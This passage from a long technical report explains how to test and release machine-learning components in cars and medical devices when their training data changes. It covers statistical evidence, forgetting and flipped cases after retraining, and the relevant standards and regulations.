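Failures can also cluster over longer stretches, for example when a vehicle drives into weather that makes repeated mistakes likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what an assessor can conclude when doubting that trials are independent. In some scenarios, a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. A probable reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a run without failures may only mean that the vehicle hasn't yet met the conditions in which it fails repeatedly.

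### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose a team runs the old and new detectors on recordings of the same 10,000 independent approaches, with these invented results:

| | New model detects the sign | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects the sign | 9,890 | 10 |
| Old model misses it | 30 | 70 |

The old model misses 100 signs and the new one misses 80. The models agree on 9,960 approaches, so the comparison depends on the other 40, of which the new model gets 30 right and the old one 10. If the models were equally good, each of these 40 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of 30 or more favouring the new model would be about 0.1%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement. This is McNemar's test. If the team had instead tested each model on its own 10,000 approaches and counted 100 and 80 misses, luck alone would produce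 a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, because one set might contain harder signs.

A paired test can show an improvement with relatively little data. If only five results change between the old and new models, and the models are equally good, the chance that all five are improvements is 1 in 32, or about 3%. An update that halves a 1% miss rate and causes no new misses would produce about five such changes in 1,000 approaches. But this shows only that the new model is better than the old one. In the table, the new model still misses 0.8% of signs, eight times the limit of 0.1%.

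The recordings need to include approaches that the old model handled correctly. If the team tests only on the old model's failures, the new model can't do worse on any of them, so even a random change may look like an improvement.

When several approaches come from one drive, the coin-toss calculation overstates the evidence, so the team can resample whole drives. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) does this with videos, drawing 10,000 random samples from the test set, allowing repeats within each, and recalculating all six detectors' scores on every sample. If a new model beats the old one in nearly every sample, the result doesn't depend on a few unusual drives.

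A team with good evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one may also be able to rely partly on the old version's record in operation, an approach that Salako and Zhao review. For the update in the table, the team would first have to explain the ten new misses.

### From the test to the whole operating domain

A team that tests each condition separately can weight the rates by exposure, as in the risk sum, to get an overall rate, and can combine the upper limits in the same way. Suppose heavy rain makes up 2% of driving, and the detector misses nothing in 368 independent approaches in heavy rain and 3,688 in other conditions. The miss rate is then below 1% in heavy rain and below 0.1% otherwise, each with 97.5% confidence. The limit for all driving is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.118%. Each of the two separate limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least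 95% confidence.

A random sample of 2,995 approaches would support a slightly lower overall limit with less work. But only about 60 of them would take place in heavy rain, and a detector that misses one sign in 30 in those conditions would have a 13% chance of missing none of the 60. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure separately for each situation, then combines the estimates. When applied to an object detector and the BDD100K driving dataset, this method exposed weaknesses in particular situations that a single overall rate hid.

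A result from one condition may not carry over to another. Patel and Jung measured 17% false detections in rain, using a threshold that held them to 9% in clear weather. A standard measure of how well the detector's uncertainty separates correct detections from false ones was slightly better in rain, so it did not reveal the increase. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause.

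Weighting can't help with a condition that nobody tested. Sahu and Carlan argue in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2024) that engineers can't easily extend test results to the entire operational domain, because test sets may be biased or contain too few critical scenes. In their first example, a stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of signs in a German dataset that had no label for snow, and 32.6% after they added synthetic snow to the images. Their second example is a component that marks railway track in images. Its dataset contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labelled features (99.71% pairwise coverage), but the weather labels did not include fog. Synthetic fog reduced the average overlap between predicted and true areas from 57.68% to 43.87%.

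The railway result clearly shows that high coverage can occur alongside a serious weakness. Neither experiment measures how large the weakness is outdoors, because real snow and fog may be easier or harder for the models than artificial snow and fog. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic images can replace recordings in a test. Even if real snow were as hard as artificial snow, snow during 1% of driving would raise the stop-sign recogniser's overall miss rate only from 3.33% to about 3.6%.

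Sahu and Carlan also tried a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. It cut the miss rate on the remaining snowy images to 7.9%, but the car gets no answer for the rejected images. Patel and Jung found the same trade-off. When their thresholds still met a 1% limit after conditions changed, they let through at most 29% of the correct detections. A team that reports a low error rate should therefore also report how often the component gave no usable output.

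Sahu and Carlan recommend improving the test set by adding images that lower the component's score. Like the hard cases in Hawkins's test set, these images help find defects but distort the average error, so the team needs a separate random sample to estimate the error rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* draws that sample from a probability model of the domain, and warns that existing test cases often don't follow that model.

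### Keeping test data separate

Once engineers train on recordings of a component's failures, as they naturally want to, they can no longer use those recordings as test evidence. Suppose a fleet sends back 50 clips of missed boar, and the team adds all 50 to the training set. If the new model then finds every boar in them, the team can't tell from the score whether it learned to recognise boar or merely memorised the clips. The team should hold back some of the clips before training, or wait for new encounters with boar.

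Dividing the clips at random isn't enough, because two clips of the same animal on the same evening may end up on opposite sides of the split between training and test data. Patel and Jung keep each recording within one set, and they point out that even separate nuScenes recordings may come from one continuous drive, with the same vehicle and weather. Cappi and colleagues require augmented copies to stay in the same set as their originals. Recordings from different days can still show the same junction, with buildings the model has learned. In medicine, two X-rays of one patient show the same anatomy, and all the X-rays from one hospital may come from the same machine.

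How strictly a team must separate training and test data depends on what it wants to claim. To claim that an X-ray program works for new patients at the same hospitals, the team must keep all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. A claim that the program works at new hospitals requires testing at hospitals that supplied no training data, and each hospital then counts as one trial. If the program works at all ten hospitals in a test, it could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals, according to the zero-failure bound.

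Reusing one test set inflates the results even if nobody trains on it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, analyse this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). If developers submit ten updates that improve nothing, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers also keep the changes that raise the score, so the model gradually adapts to the peculiarities of those test cases.

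One remedy is to tell the developers only whether each update passed. This limits what they can learn and makes it possible to correct for the number of attempts. With ten updates, the developers could reach 1,023 different tests, depending on the earlier answers. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance equally among these tests, so each update may have only about a 0.005% chance of passing by luck. Many useful updates would fail such a strict test. Feng and colleagues relax the correction by carrying forward the unused error allowance after each approval and accounting for the similarity between successive models. In their experiments, this approved substantially more good updates while controlling the rate of bad approvals.

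The other remedy is to test each version on new data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a process in which developers lock each version before anyone collects the data that will decide its approval, so they can't have fitted the model to that data. Every round of testing then requires a new data collection, which for a limit of 0.1% means at least 2,995 new independent trials.

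### Simulating rare events

For serious accidents, even a large fleet may not drive enough hours. If the limit were one injury in ten million hours, the team would need about 30 million hours of driving without an injury, and as many again after an update. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "approval trap". The paper describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

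Their approach is to test each component and use the results to calculate the failure probability of the whole system. In one example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each encounter 1,000 pedestrians. The camera misses none, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. The engineers estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The car brakes if at least two of the three sensors detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, the engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many as in each sensor's test.

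The formula gives an average estimate, so it is less cautious than the zero-failure bound, which allows a failure rate of up to 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a miss. The assumption that the sensors fail independently matters more. If a common cause blinded two sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble with stationary objects, and their model includes such shared causes.

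They then simulate complete encounters. In one scenario, which occurs about once in 50 hours, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. To measure how the sensors perform, engineers re-enact it 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds and positions drawn at random from fleet data. A computer uses these measurements to simulate 100,000 encounters, calculates the speed of any collision and converts it into a probability of injury. The result is 5.6 injuries of at least moderate severity per 100,000 encounters, or about 1.1 per million hours. That rate is roughly ten times the risk budget for the whole system, so the engineers in the example limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

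The best argument for simulation is that a rare accident is often a combination of fairly common circumstances, such as late detection on a slippery road. Engineers can observe each circumstance many times without seeing the accident. They can also simulate dangerous combinations more often than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If slippery roads appear ten times as often in the simulation as in reality, each run with a slippery road counts as a tenth of a run.

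A simulation gives a reliable estimate of risk only if the simulated circumstances occur together as often as they do in reality. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. If late detection and poor grip each occur in 1% of encounters, a simulation that draws them independently will combine them in about one encounter in 10,000. If rain causes both, they might actually coincide in almost one encounter in 100.

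The simulation draws its sensor errors from measurements, which must also come from the current software. Errors measured before a dataset update no longer apply. Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data on the test track, so engineers can run each new software version on it without repeating the drives. Engineers could also use these recordings for a paired comparison of the old and new models.

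Finally, engineers must compare the simulation with the vehicle. Werling and colleagues select some of the simulated cases and check whether the real car behaves the same way, which they call back-to-back testing. They also report a margin of error for the simulated injury rate, about 19% either way, but it reflects only the number of simulated encounters. A hundred times as many encounters would shrink it to about 2% even if the simulation had the wrong friction for wet roads, so it can't replace back-to-back testing.

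## Can retraining on new data make a component worse elsewhere?

Retraining can make a component worse in conditions that the update was never meant to affect, even while its average accuracy rises. A small loss can be enough to cancel the benefit. In the invented heavy-rain example, the update takes 15 percentage points off the error rate in 2% of driving. If all errors are equally severe, the gain disappears once the error rate in the rest of driving rises by:

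break-even rise = exposure × fall in error ÷ (1 − exposure) = 2% × 15 points ÷ 98% ≈ 0.31 points

This is where the 1.31% limit in the first section comes from. If errors in heavy rain do three times as much harm as other errors, the limit is 1.92%. In the city where it rains heavily 10% of the time, the limit is 2.67%. The loss may also be concentrated in one condition. If dry nights make up a tenth of driving, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% on dry nights alone cancels the gain.

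### Why a change spreads

A neural network uses largely the same parameters to recognize a pedestrian in a downpour and a pedestrian in sunshine. Adjusting those parameters to fit new images therefore also changes its output for old ones.

New images also change the mix of the training data. If the share of heavy-rain images rises from 2% to 20%, the share of all other images falls from 98% to 80%, so errors on them count for less in the average that training minimises. The effect of such a shift varies, and *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes that it depends on how strongly the model separates the groups in its internal representation.

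Training is also partly random, because it starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) notes that engineers can repeat a run exactly by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Fixing the seed doesn't help much when the dataset changes, because the same seed will then put different images into each training step.

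Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how much chance in training affects which images a model gets wrong. They trained the same network twice on the same photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The error rates were almost identical, at 30.24% and 30.29%. Yet on 6.44% of the test images, the second model was wrong where the first had been right, an error called a negative flip.

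### Forgetting

The largest losses occur when engineers take a trained model and continue training it only on new data. Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025), in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, did this with a model that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or pedestrian. The scores show how well the predicted areas overlap with the true ones, out of 100:

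| Training | Clear days | Night, snow, rain and fog |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each dataset | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Clear days first, then only bad conditions | 41.6 | 61.8 |
| One model trained on both together | 62.0 | 61.4 |

A team that tested only in bad conditions would have seen a small improvement and missed the loss of almost a third of the clear-day score. Using a simulated dataset, Muralidhara and colleagues trained a model on five conditions in turn, apparently ending with overcast daylight. Its final score at night was 29.5, compared with 77.8 for a model trained only on night scenes. Its score on daytime rain fell much less, from 84.1 to 72.6, probably because those scenes look more like the later training images.

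Training only on new data may not even help with the new task. *RECALL* (2026) describes robot-control models trained further on recordings of how to recover from mistakes. With the new recordings alone, the best model succeeded in 56.4% of attempts at tasks it was meant to retain and 0.4% of attempts at the tasks the recordings covered. With the old data mixed in, these figures were 95.6% and 49.2%.

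Some driving components now start from large models that other companies have trained on general images and text. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, found that training such models further on driving data erodes the general knowledge that is meant to help them handle unusual situations. Driving teams often can't mix the original training data back in because they never had it. Mao and colleagues instead leave the original parameters unchanged and send each scene through added "knowledge experts" chosen for that scene.

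### False cues from a new source

Even when engineers keep all the old data, a new source can introduce a misleading pattern. Suppose one hospital has many pneumonia patients and another has few. In the combined dataset, the hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia, so a model can reduce its training error by recognising the X-ray machine.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested whether adding training data can make a model worse for some patients, using four chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. They trained a model on one dataset, added a second, and tested both versions on patients from both hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded each version's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding the second dataset lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, although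 it made the training data more like the test data.

In 37 of the 47 cases, the model improved on the groups for which guessing by hospital gives the right answer and got worse on the others. The hospital is easy to detect from the images. A network could tell two of the four datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only an eight-by-eight-pixel patch from the middle of each image.

One remedy is to remove images until both hospitals have the same share of sick patients. Balancing the data this way raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but training on the combined dataset then beat training on the single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Where the second dataset had helped before balancing, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it removed useful images.

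A more extreme case appears in mammography. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with 5,997 screening examinations from a Canadian province, of which 149 were suspicious. To give the model more positive examples, they added only abnormal images from two outside collections. On local patients, the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random suspicious image above a random normal one) fell from 0.737 to 0.620. The model found 53% of suspicious images instead of 66%, with no reduction in false alarms.

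The same image-processing network could identify the source of an image almost perfectly, so the model may plausibly have used the source as a false cue. The outside collections may also have crowded out the roughly 100 suspicious local examinations in the training set, because each training step used a fixed number of positive images and the collections hold more than 3,000 cases. Adding healthy images from the same sources could help separate the two explanations, but those collections contain no normal screening examinations.

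Adding data only from similar sources may reduce the risk of making a component worse. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as similar if it often confused them. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But across all pairs of hospitals, this measure correlated only weakly with the change in performance (−0.30). At the same hospital, adding the three similar sources also reduced accuracy for the worst-served patient group from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain this drop, which in a group of eight would be a difference of two patients.

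More recent work on glaucoma gives a reason to pool training data even when one source alone would give better results. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), researchers trained five models on two datasets combined and tested them on a third. Their average AUC was 0.048 lower than with training on the better source alone and 0.034 higher than with the worse one. A team can't tell which source is better without labelled images from the new site, so pooling avoids the risk of choosing the worse one.

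### A changed class balance

An update can also change a component's decisions simply by making one class more common in the training data. If the model's outputs are accurate probabilities, and only the class proportions change, the odds it gives to a class change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the class in the new data ÷ odds in the old data)

Suppose boar appear in 10% of the training images, and a team raises this to 30%. An unclear shape that the old model gave a 30% probability of being a boar now gets 62%. If the car brakes at 50%, it will brake for this shape. The car will miss fewer boar but also brake for more bushes, even if the model has learned nothing new about what boar look like.

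The same arithmetic may explain part of what Compton and colleagues found. A model that learns that pneumonia is rare at one hospital gives that hospital's patients lower scores. If the cut-off stays the same, the model misses more of the sick patients, even if it ranks patients as well as before. Resetting the cut-off would correct this without new data.

Engineers should check cut-offs after every update. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* reports that, with a cut-off of 60, version 6 of the tuberculosis screening program CAD4TB found 92% of cases and avoided about 43% of the confirmatory tests. Version 7 was more accurate overall, but the same cut-off gave different results. The researchers attribute this to a large change in the network and recommend evaluating each version as if it were a new product.

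### Flipped cases in a better model

Negative flips occur even when an update clearly lowers the overall error rate. Yan and colleagues trained one model on half of the ImageNet training images and another on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. For every 100 test images, the new model corrected about nine errors and introduced about four.

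Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found the same pattern in a commercial product. They ran two versions of a mammography program on 117,709 examinations from Norway. The newer version had a changed architecture as well as more training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the data. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. These are the cancers that moved into or out of the highest of ten risk scores:

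| Cancers | Gained the top score | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 737 found at screening | 58 | 11 |
| 200 found between screenings | 23 | 24 |

The update brought no net improvement at this score for cancers found between screenings, although it changed the result for almost a quarter of them. Of the 11 screening cancers that lost the top score, ten were invasive, and six of those were of the most aggressive grade. That is a much higher share than among all the screening cancers, but the numbers are too small to show a pattern. Radiologists may still find a cancer that gets a lower score.

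In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signs that predict which cases will flip from right to wrong when a language model is updated, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' outputs. The best sign depended on the task and the update, and combining several rarely improved on the best single one. A team therefore can't rely on rechecking only the cases the model was unsure about.

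### Training on old and new data together

In Muralidhara and colleagues' study, training jointly on old and new data kept the clear-day score and nearly all of the gain in bad conditions. This requires storing the old data, keeping the right to use it, and training for longer. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, Sanders and Harang (2023) instead continued training an existing model on new data mixed with a small amount of old data. Among the methods they compared for limiting forgetting, this gave the best overall accuracy across time periods, especially when they also penalised changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data. It also cost far less than training from scratch.

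Replacing lost data with artificial data can make a component perform worse. When Muralidhara and colleagues mixed in generated clear-day images, labelled by the old model, the clear-day score fell to 29.9, compared with 41.6 without them. Some of the images were unrealistic, and their labels were wrong. They had more success with a separate network for each condition and a small program that chooses between the networks. This preserved the scores and added only 3 to 6 milliseconds per image, but each new condition requires another network.

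Even when the old data is kept, a retrained model can get cases wrong that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues found this even though their larger training set included all the images in the smaller one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports the same problem with language classifiers and proposes using parameters that lie between those of the old and new models.

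### Penalties for flipped cases

Engineers can add a term to the loss function that penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, makes the penalty six times as heavy for training images that the old model classified correctly. When they retrained on the same data, it cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

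The loss of accuracy was larger in the experiment that doubled the data. Flips fell from 3.98% to 2.85%, but the overall error rate rose from 23.65% to 24.77%. The new model lost about two corrections for each flip it avoided. If all errors are equally harmful, that makes it worse overall. The trade could still be worthwhile if new errors are more dangerous, for instance because drivers have learned where they can trust the old version.

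Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, have since reduced negative flips on ImageNet without raising the error rate, for updates that add new classes. Ordinary retraining flipped 9.15% of cases, with an overall error rate of 32.88%. Focal distillation reduced the flips to 7.55% but raised the error rate to 34.70%. Their method reduced the flips to 6.09%, with an error rate of 32.76%. It requires training two new models, because the final one learns from both the old model and an ordinarily retrained one.

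Averaging several networks also reduces flips. With 16 networks in each version, Yan and colleagues reduced them to 1.70%, but running the networks took roughly 16 times as much computation. They varied only the random start, whereas an update also changes the data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested models retrained on different samples of the data. Averaging networks that differed only in their random start did not consistently make predictions more stable. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, a method called bagging, did so in every comparison.

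### Regression suites and release thresholds

A regression suite is a set of test cases that every new version must pass. Engineers add a case whenever they correct a dangerous failure. They can group the cases by hazard, with one group for children stepping out from behind parked cars and another for road signs that an earlier version mistook for vehicles. The results for each group then show which hazards the new version handles worse, which an average would hide.

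Random flips make it hard to demand a perfect result. In the experiment that doubled the data, the new model failed on 5.6% of the images that the old one had classified correctly. At that rate, it would have a 0.3% chance of passing 100 independent cases without a new failure. A good pedestrian detector should flip less often, but requiring a perfect result on a large suite would still block many useful updates. The team could instead require one only for a short list of severe hazards, judged by whether the car brakes in time rather than by single images, and set a maximum error rate for everything else. Like any test set that developers reuse, the suite also needs regular additions.

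A team can apply the same idea to slices by setting release thresholds. It might require the error rate at night to stay below 1.2%, however much the rate in rain improves. This would have caught the loss on dry nights in the earlier example. It requires more test data, since every slice needs enough independent cases, and it produces more false alarms. If a team tests 20 slices separately, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless update, it will reject such an update 64% of the time unless it corrects for the number of tests.

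The maximum acceptable error rate for a new release should not be set only relative to the previous release. If each release may be 0.05 percentage points worse than the one before, six releases can raise an error rate from 1% to 1.3%. In medicine, this gradual decline is called bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports that bio-creep occurred regularly in simulations of approval rules that did not control the rate of mistaken approvals. Rules that controlled this rate limited the decline and still approved most useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* adds that guarantees on this rate can fail if patients or conditions change over time.

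### Silent running, staged release and rollback

Before a new version takes control, engineers can run it alongside the old one on the same live data, with only the old version's output taking effect. Reviewers examine the cases where the two disagree, which include every flip. This takes extra computing power and reviewers' time, and it can't reveal errors that both versions make. For a component that steers the car, the test is also open-loop, because the new version's output doesn't affect the data it receives next.

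In medicine, it may take years to learn whether a prediction was correct. Larsen and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed up to two years after a negative screening. A hospital that ran the new version silently for three months would see that some scores had dropped, but might not learn for another two years which of those patients had cancer.

Staged release limits the harm from a bad update by giving it to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose an update causes one dangerous error per million kilometres, and each car drives 20,000 kilometres a year. In four weeks, a fleet of 10,000 cars would produce about 15 such errors, while a first group of 100 cars would have a 14% chance of producing even one. For the same reason, four weeks without an error in the small group are weak evidence that the update is safe, and a trial in July does not test it in snow. Meanwhile, the other 9,900 cars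 still have the gap the update was meant to close.

Monitoring has to continue after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking whether vehicles in service still meet the measures on which the company based its approval. Hospitals can track how often radiologists disagree with a program. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, 33 users in Moscow disagreed with the application in 20.8% of 8,406 responses. A sudden rise in this rate after an update would be a reason to investigate, although a radiologist and a program can agree and both be wrong.

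If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the team can roll back to the old version, but it can only do this quickly if it has kept that version ready to install and compatible with the rest of the system. Sheng and Lu suggest a partial alternative, in which software sends only the riskiest cases to the old model. They describe it as a proof of concept, and it requires keeping both models available. Rolling back also brings back the gap the update was meant to fill, so the team in the heavy-rain example may need to keep the cars off the road in heavy rain until it has a better update.

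## What do standards and regulators require when training data changes?

A team that retrains a component and finds no new failures may still need permission to release it. In the United States, a medical device maker can get advance approval for retraining that it has described in detail. In the European Union, makers of some products will have to repeat their safety assessment after certain changes, under a law that takes full effect in 2028. The main specification on AI in cars is voluntary, and the machine-learning rules for aircraft are still drafts.

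### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to Hawkins, it requires manufacturers to define a lifecycle for each dataset, from gathering the data to maintaining it, and to be able to revise the dataset when the component shows weaknesses in use. Manufacturers must also analyse the dataset for insufficiencies, find the root causes, and work out whether the insufficiencies could violate a safety requirement. HAZOP and the other techniques described earlier suit this step. Dataset requirements must then specify how to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies, and engineers must be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement.

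Traceability is particularly useful when the data has to change. Suppose engineers learn that the detector in a fleet of cars misses boar at dusk. They start from the safety requirement that the car detect obstacles in time to stop, and trace it to the dataset requirements that support it. If one of these calls for images of large animals in low light, the collectors didn't meet it and need to gather more. If none does, the team has to correct the specification first. The manufacturer must also tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle that the component meets its requirements only under some conditions, so that they can restrict the function at dusk until the update is ready.

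None of the requirements Hawkins lists includes a minimum number of images or a percentage of coverage. The precision threshold of 0.90 in the traffic-sign example applies only to that example. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for one document to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. So each manufacturer has to make its own argument that its component is safe enough. This is appropriate because a parking sensor and a motorway pilot need very different evidence, but it also means that two manufacturers could both conform with very different amounts of data.

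According to its table of contents, the specification has about six pages on dataset safety analysis and less than one on dataset maintenance. The chapter on operation covers field data collection, the evaluation of risks found in the field, and countermeasures. It ends with about a page on "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment".

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, not a law. Its requirements use the word "shall", but they bind only manufacturers that claim to conform to it or whose customers or regulators require them to.

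### Aviation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal does not yet bind manufacturers. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A second proposal has to follow before the specifications take effect in practice. EASA told the trade publication Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules.

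According to the conference paper, EASA expects applicants to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data is of good quality and representative. They should also keep the dataset under configuration control, which means being able to tell exactly which version of the data produced which model. EASA holds that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Adding a thousand new runway images therefore changes the product, even if the code stays the same.

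EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. It applies the same principle to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool needs qualification, which is formal evidence that it works properly, if a safety-related activity relies on its unchecked output, but it may not if people independently check all of its output. In a dataset update, a program that labels new runway images might not need qualification if people check every label, but it probably would if they check only a sample.

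The European aviation standards body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are also writing a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are not due until June 2027, so engineers may have the standard for six months before they have examples of how to apply it.

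Following ED-324 will become the easiest route to approval if EASA recognises it as a way to comply with its rules, as it has done with the standard for conventional aircraft software. Until then, applicants have to work out with EASA what evidence it will accept. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises late in certification.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an authorised medical device must consider whether each significant change needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make them without a new submission.

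The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts. The table applies them to an invented program that finds enlarged hearts in chest X-rays:

| Part of the plan | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | States which changes the maker intends to make | Retrain up to four times a year on images from new hospitals and newer X-ray machines; the purpose and the patient population stay the same |
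| Modification protocol | States how the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release | Test each version on new images from hospitals that supplied no training data; release it only if it finds at least 90% of enlarged hearts and no patient group falls more than two percentage points below the originally authorised version |
| Impact assessment | Weighs benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls the risks | Benefit: fewer misses on newer machines. Risk: the model learns to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Control: report results separately for sick and healthy patients from each machine |

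Under the plan, the maker can release a retrained version that finds 93% of enlarged hearts, provided performance doesn't drop too far for any group, but can't release one that finds 88%. The plan doesn't cover extending the program to children's X-rays, because that changes the patient population. The maker compares each version with the originally authorised one, not the latest one, to prevent the bio-creep described earlier.

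Manufacturers were using predetermined change control plans before the law mentioned them. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, a program that helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart. The agency later highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications.

With such a plan, the FDA approves a procedure before the new data exists, so a weakness in the test affects every later update. If the test hospitals in the example all serve mainly white patients, four updates a year could pass without anyone learning how well the program works for other patients. The guidance is not binding, but by law a maker that departs from its authorised plan loses the exemption for that change.

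In June, ISO (2026) published broader guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, to help makers apply ISO 14971, the general standard for medical-device risk management, to machine learning. The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises its fit with ISO 14971 and notes that it adds no new process or requirements. A maker can therefore comply with ISO 14971 without following the new guidance.

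In a late draft, ISO (2025) recognised that a model may need retraining after a period of use, and that some models learn continuously from patient data. It stressed that makers should set acceptance criteria at the start of development, which for an update means choosing the pass mark before seeing how the retrained model scores. Training and test data must not overlap, and either may consist of synthetic patients. A maker could therefore add generated X-rays to a training set, and the device would presumably stay within the guidance as long as it did not itself use generative AI.

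### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these regimes, and its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the data rules as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test sets must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and omissions as possible. They must reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The Commission's non-binding summary on the same page overstates the rule on errors by calling for data "free of errors".

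The rules require data to be only sufficiently representative, and a combination of datasets may meet that standard where a single one does not. Training sets commonly over-represent rare hazards, and a provider could plausibly argue that such a set complies when combined with a test set that reflects ordinary use. No court has ruled on that argument, since the rules don't apply yet.

The EU's rules for most high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under most EU product-safety laws, including medical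 devices.

Only a few articles of the EU AI Act apply directly to cars and aircraft, which fall under a separate list of laws. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to meet Article 10 as it stands. Instead, the EU has to write the requirements into each sector's rules, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's attempt to do so for aviation.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This could discourage useful updates. A provider that knows its X-ray program does badly on a new machine might not retrain it, for fear of losing the exemption. But the provision refers to design and does not mention training data, so a provider could also argue that adding new images alone would not end the exemption.

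### When a retrained model counts as a new system

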